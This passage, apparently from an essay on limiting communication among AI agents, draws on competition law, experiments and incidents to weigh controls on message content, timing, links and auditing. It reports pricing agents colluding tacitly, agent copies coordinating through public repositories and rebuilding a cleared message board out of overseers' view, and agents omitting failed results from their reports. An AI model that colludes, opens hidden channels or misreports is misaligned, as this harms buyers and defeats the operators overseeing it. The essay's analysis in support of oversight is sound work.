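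(7 × 7 × 9/7) / 3² = 7.

A single agent with every reading would also reach odds of 7 to 1, so in this kind of task an operator could keep the raw readings private without losing accuracy.

Chu and Shen also tested whether an agent should ask for information before another sends it. One agent had an error code, and the other had a manual listing 16 or 64 codes, each marked for service or not. Messages could total at most 64 tokens. A reader answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the second agent sent as much of the manual as would fit, and all 100 when the first agent began by giving its code.

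In principle, sending a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries takes 64 bits, while asking about one entry takes six bits for the code and one for the reply. Asking also reveals less of the manual, because the reply discloses only one entry, but the agent holding the manual learns which code the asker has.

The advantage of asking first depended on how the agent wrote the manual. In a compact notation, the whole manual fitted into 64 tokens, and sending it at once worked as well as asking. A manual with 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the reader answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until it had eight times as much room to reason. Asking first also only works if the agent makes the request. Gemma, a small model from Google, left out its code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with this method than without it.

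These were artificial tasks for small models, and a program copied the facts, so agents couldn't misreport them. Still, they show why a short message may be useless. A short message can also do a lot of damage. "Hold at 10 from Monday" is enough for two pricing agents to start a cartel. A limit meant to protect third parties therefore has to specify what the messages may contain.

### How competition law limits content

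An operator can limit communication only for agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Sellers' agents belong to rival companies, so no single operator can restrict them all, and the companies may not want them restricted.

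Competition law already restricts what rivals can tell each other. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors start from the principle that each company must decide independently how to act in the market. The Commission judges exchanges of information case by case, but it is much more suspicious of some kinds of information than others.

| What rivals exchange | How the Commission generally regards it |
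|---|---|
| Their own future prices or quantities | Particularly likely to lead to collusion |
| Recent figures for each company | Can help companies detect and punish cheating |
| Figures for each company, more than a year old | Treated as harmless history in past cases |
| Totals that hide each company's figures | Unlikely to restrict competition, except among a few large sellers |
| Technical standards and safety matters | Generally not sensitive |

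These distinctions follow from how collusion works. Knowing each other's future prices helps sellers agree on what to charge, and seeing recent figures for each seller helps them notice when someone undercuts the agreed price. Totals usually don't reveal who cheated, but in a small and stable market, knowing that someone did may be enough to sustain the collusion.

Old figures should also make punishment slower. The two shops in the earlier example saw each other's prices every day, and their agreement held if the daily discount factor δ was at least one half. Suppose instead that a shop can go on undercutting for *L* days, until sales figures come out. The agreement then holds if

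δ<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 1/2.

If a shop values next year's profit at 95% of this year's, a one-year delay gives a δ<sup>*L*</sup> of 0.95, so even a delay that long wouldn't stop the collusion. But if the market also has only a 50% chance of still existing in its current form a year later, δ<sup>*L*</sup> falls to 0.475 and the agreement fails. A delay therefore protects buyers much better in a changing market than in a stable one. The Commission also considers collusion more likely in stable markets.

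The Commission suggests that figures may count as historical if they are several times older than the usual pricing cycle. For agents that change prices every hour, figures could meet that test within a day. But the formula depends on the sellers' patience over the whole delay, and a delay of one day would hardly weaken a cartel. A rule for pricing agents should therefore base the minimum age of figures on how soon punishment would have to follow cheating to deter it, not just on how often the agents change prices.

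When companies have a good reason to pool data, the Commission suggests a trustee, an independent party that collects everyone's figures and returns only the combined result. A program could do the same for agents, but it would have to be unable to pass on individual figures or recommend prices, because the Commission warns that a shared pricing tool fed with rivals' confidential data could amount to collusion.

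The law also covers unsolicited messages. If a company receives a rival's pricing plans, the Commission presumes that it uses them unless it openly objects or reports them. Designers could similarly require an agent that is offered a rival's future prices to refuse to discuss them and to tell the people responsible for the agent.

These rules are less useful outside markets. Agents that write software together have no prices to hide from each other, so their designer would have to work out which information could help them harm outsiders. Passwords and access to other people's systems would be obvious candidates.

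### When agents exchange messages

The simplest limit on timing is to have every agent answer before it reads any other agent's answer. This prevents information cascades and preserves the independent errors that a vote can cancel out. The agents can still exchange evidence afterwards, and the operator can compare the answers from before and after the exchange.

On longer tasks, agents could alternate between working alone and sharing their results. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested this with groups of three people. Each person had 17 attempts to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Some groups saw each other's routes after every attempt, some saw them every third round, and some never did. In a second set of trials, people could also reload their own best route with one click.

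| Contact | Different routes tried per group | Found the best route | Found it when they could reload their own best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 21.4 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 27.5 | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| Never | 30.5 | 44.1% | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact found the best route more often than groups with constant contact. They didn't find it significantly more often than groups with no contact, but their average route was better. Even the person with the group's best route improved most when they saw the others' routes after a period alone. Worse routes can still contain good sections, and people who had worked separately had more varied sections to share.

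The benefit nearly disappeared when people could reload their own best route, because they then explored less. AI agents usually keep their earlier work in memory or in files, so they may behave more like the people who could reload, and breaks in communication might not help them as much.

Breaks in communication also can't make agents explore if they all start in the same place. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had 16 copies of GPT-OSS-120B search a grid for the highest payoff. Each copy saw the choices and payoffs of three others, and the pattern of links varied between groups. By default, the copies tended to start in the centre. Telling them in one sentence to choose their first square at random raised the average payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst patterns of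 links.

He and colleagues show that telling agents to start differently can matter more than choosing who sees whose results. They didn't vary how often the agents communicated, so they didn't test intermittent contact.

### Who communicates with whom

Dividing agents into separate groups limits how many of them one mistake can reach. If 12 agents can all write to each other, a false claim from one can reach the other 11 directly. If they work in four groups of three, the claim can reach only two others until the groups share their results. The separation also keeps a useful fact within its group until then.

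Moving members between groups can reduce this drawback. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which groups of six people tried to discover a series of chemical compounds that built on one another. Six people who worked in pairs and changed partners twice got further than six who all worked together. Changing partners let discoveries spread after the pairs had explored different possibilities. It could also spread an undetected mistake, so it would help to check a group's results before moving one of its members.

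Another option is to send everything through a hub, a central agent that receives all messages and decides what to pass on. A hub needs few links and gives the operator one place to enforce limits on content. But *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) points out that changing who is connected to whom still lets the sender decide what each reader sees. If the hub is mistaken or compromised, it can spread a false claim to every agent and keep them from seeing each other's objections. A hub also slows the work. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, replaced the main agent with shared notes and a list of open tasks because agents otherwise waste time waiting for each other or redoing each other's work.

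*CoAct*, a system presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, limits what agents can do alone instead of appointing a hub. Agents can independently use tools that change nothing, such as web search, and write short notes in a shared memory about what matters for the decision. They have to decide together on any action that changes something outside the conversation, such as making a booking.

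This could prevent a failure like the one with the food orders, where an agent committed before reading a colleague's message. In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, CoAct did better than single agents, silent teams and teams that talked freely. It also used tokens more efficiently than free discussion. But larger teams and stronger models didn't always do better.

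Those tests measured performance, so they don't show whether CoAct protects third parties. Joint commitment gives every agent a chance to object before anything irreversible happens, but that helps only if at least one agent recognises the harm and the others take its objection seriously. If all the agents favour a harmful action, they can commit to it as easily as to a good one. A designer worried about this could require a person to approve the most consequential actions.

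### Who can read the messages

Making private channels readable by every agent would prevent secret agreements, but it would also spread the senders' mistakes and give their views more influence. The operator can avoid these side effects by keeping a complete record that auditors can read and other agents can't. In the earlier invoice example, agent A could send the bank record only to B and the company's auditor, who would then know why the vote changed.

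Recording agents' messages helps only if someone reads them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it once cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was. At ten seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files the agents eventually exchanged would take a person about 194 hours to read. An operator can use software to select what to read, but agents are also easier to supervise when they send fewer and clearer messages. This is a reason to restrict communication even when all of it is open to inspection.

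An auditor also needs to see how the agents' messages fit together. In the hacking campaign that used Claude, each task looked harmless on its own. Someone who read one agent's record at a time could miss a plan that would be obvious from all the records together.

A message isn't harmless just because it is public, either. A company that publicly announces what it might charge next year gives customers little they can use, and may be telling rivals what it wants them to do. The European Commission therefore treats some public announcements as possible collusion. By contrast, petrol stations that display their current prices help drivers compare them, even though rival stations can read the signs too. Operators of pricing agents should ask whether buyers can act on a message as well as whether they can read it.

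Restricting who can read useful information can also cause harm. If the largest companies in a market pool important data and exclude a smaller rival, the rival may no longer be able to compete. The Commission suggests fair and open conditions for access to such data. The same problem could arise if agents from different companies shared warnings about fraud and newcomers couldn't join.

### Coordination without an approved channel

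One objection to restricting communication is that agents can coordinate without it. Sellers' agents have kept prices high just by watching each other. *Great Minds Think Alike* describes a method that gives agents a memory of cooperation rules in advance, so that they can act together without sending messages. Removing a channel does little to stop agents from coordinating if they have already learned the same rules.

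Restricting communication makes more difference to agents that different developers built independently. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that leading models struggle to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even in very simple games, largely because they don't understand the coordination problem well and reason poorly about what their partner believes. So a restriction can still hinder harmful coordination between such agents, though it can't rule it out, and it will hinder useful coordination for the same reason.

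Agents may also use a channel the designer overlooked. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave agents a shared store of data without telling them that anyone else was using it. Some still succeeded together, and only through the store. Success depended on whether an agent wrote down its intermediate result and later looked at the store again. Adding the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" made agents look again, and removing it stopped them. Some of this may not have been communication in the usual sense, because an agent can use another's result without either intending to communicate.

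This has happened outside experiments designed to look for it. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between separate test runs, and that OpenAI's agents eventually rebuilt their message board after it was cleared. A designer who removes the messaging tool should therefore also consider every file, database and website that one agent can write to and another can read. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own labelled area of this shared storage and recording activity there.

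Overlooked channels are also a reason to keep at least one approved channel. Without one, agents that need each other's help may look harder for another way to get it, which may be more difficult for the operator to supervise. The incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents can't show whether an approved channel would have prevented this, because those agents were supposed to work alone and had no approved channel.

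### Losing the chance to correct mistakes

The most harmful effect of restricting communication may be that agents no longer correct each other. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents solved problems such as colouring a network so that no two neighbours had the same colour. They generally believed what their neighbours told them, sometimes wrongly, but they also noticed and helped resolve conflicts between other agents' choices. Limiting the links between agents could prevent both the errors and the corrections.

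*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) estimates how many links groups of agents need before their wrong hypotheses die out. Below that number, agents keep pursuing ideas that another agent has already disproved. Agents needed more links when they could decide for themselves what to write, because they often left out failed experiments, and the number rose as they reported fewer results.

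When GPT-6-luna, a recent OpenAI model, used more reasoning effort, the number of links needed almost always went up. The agents tended to follow the same, most informative line of search, so they had fewer different results to share.

A designer can restrict the form of messages instead of the number of links between agents. If agents had to report every test and its result, including failures, and could write nothing else, their messages would cover less than free conversation but be more useful for finding mistakes. The form would also need a place for objections, because an agent that notices another agent about to harm someone may have no test result to report.
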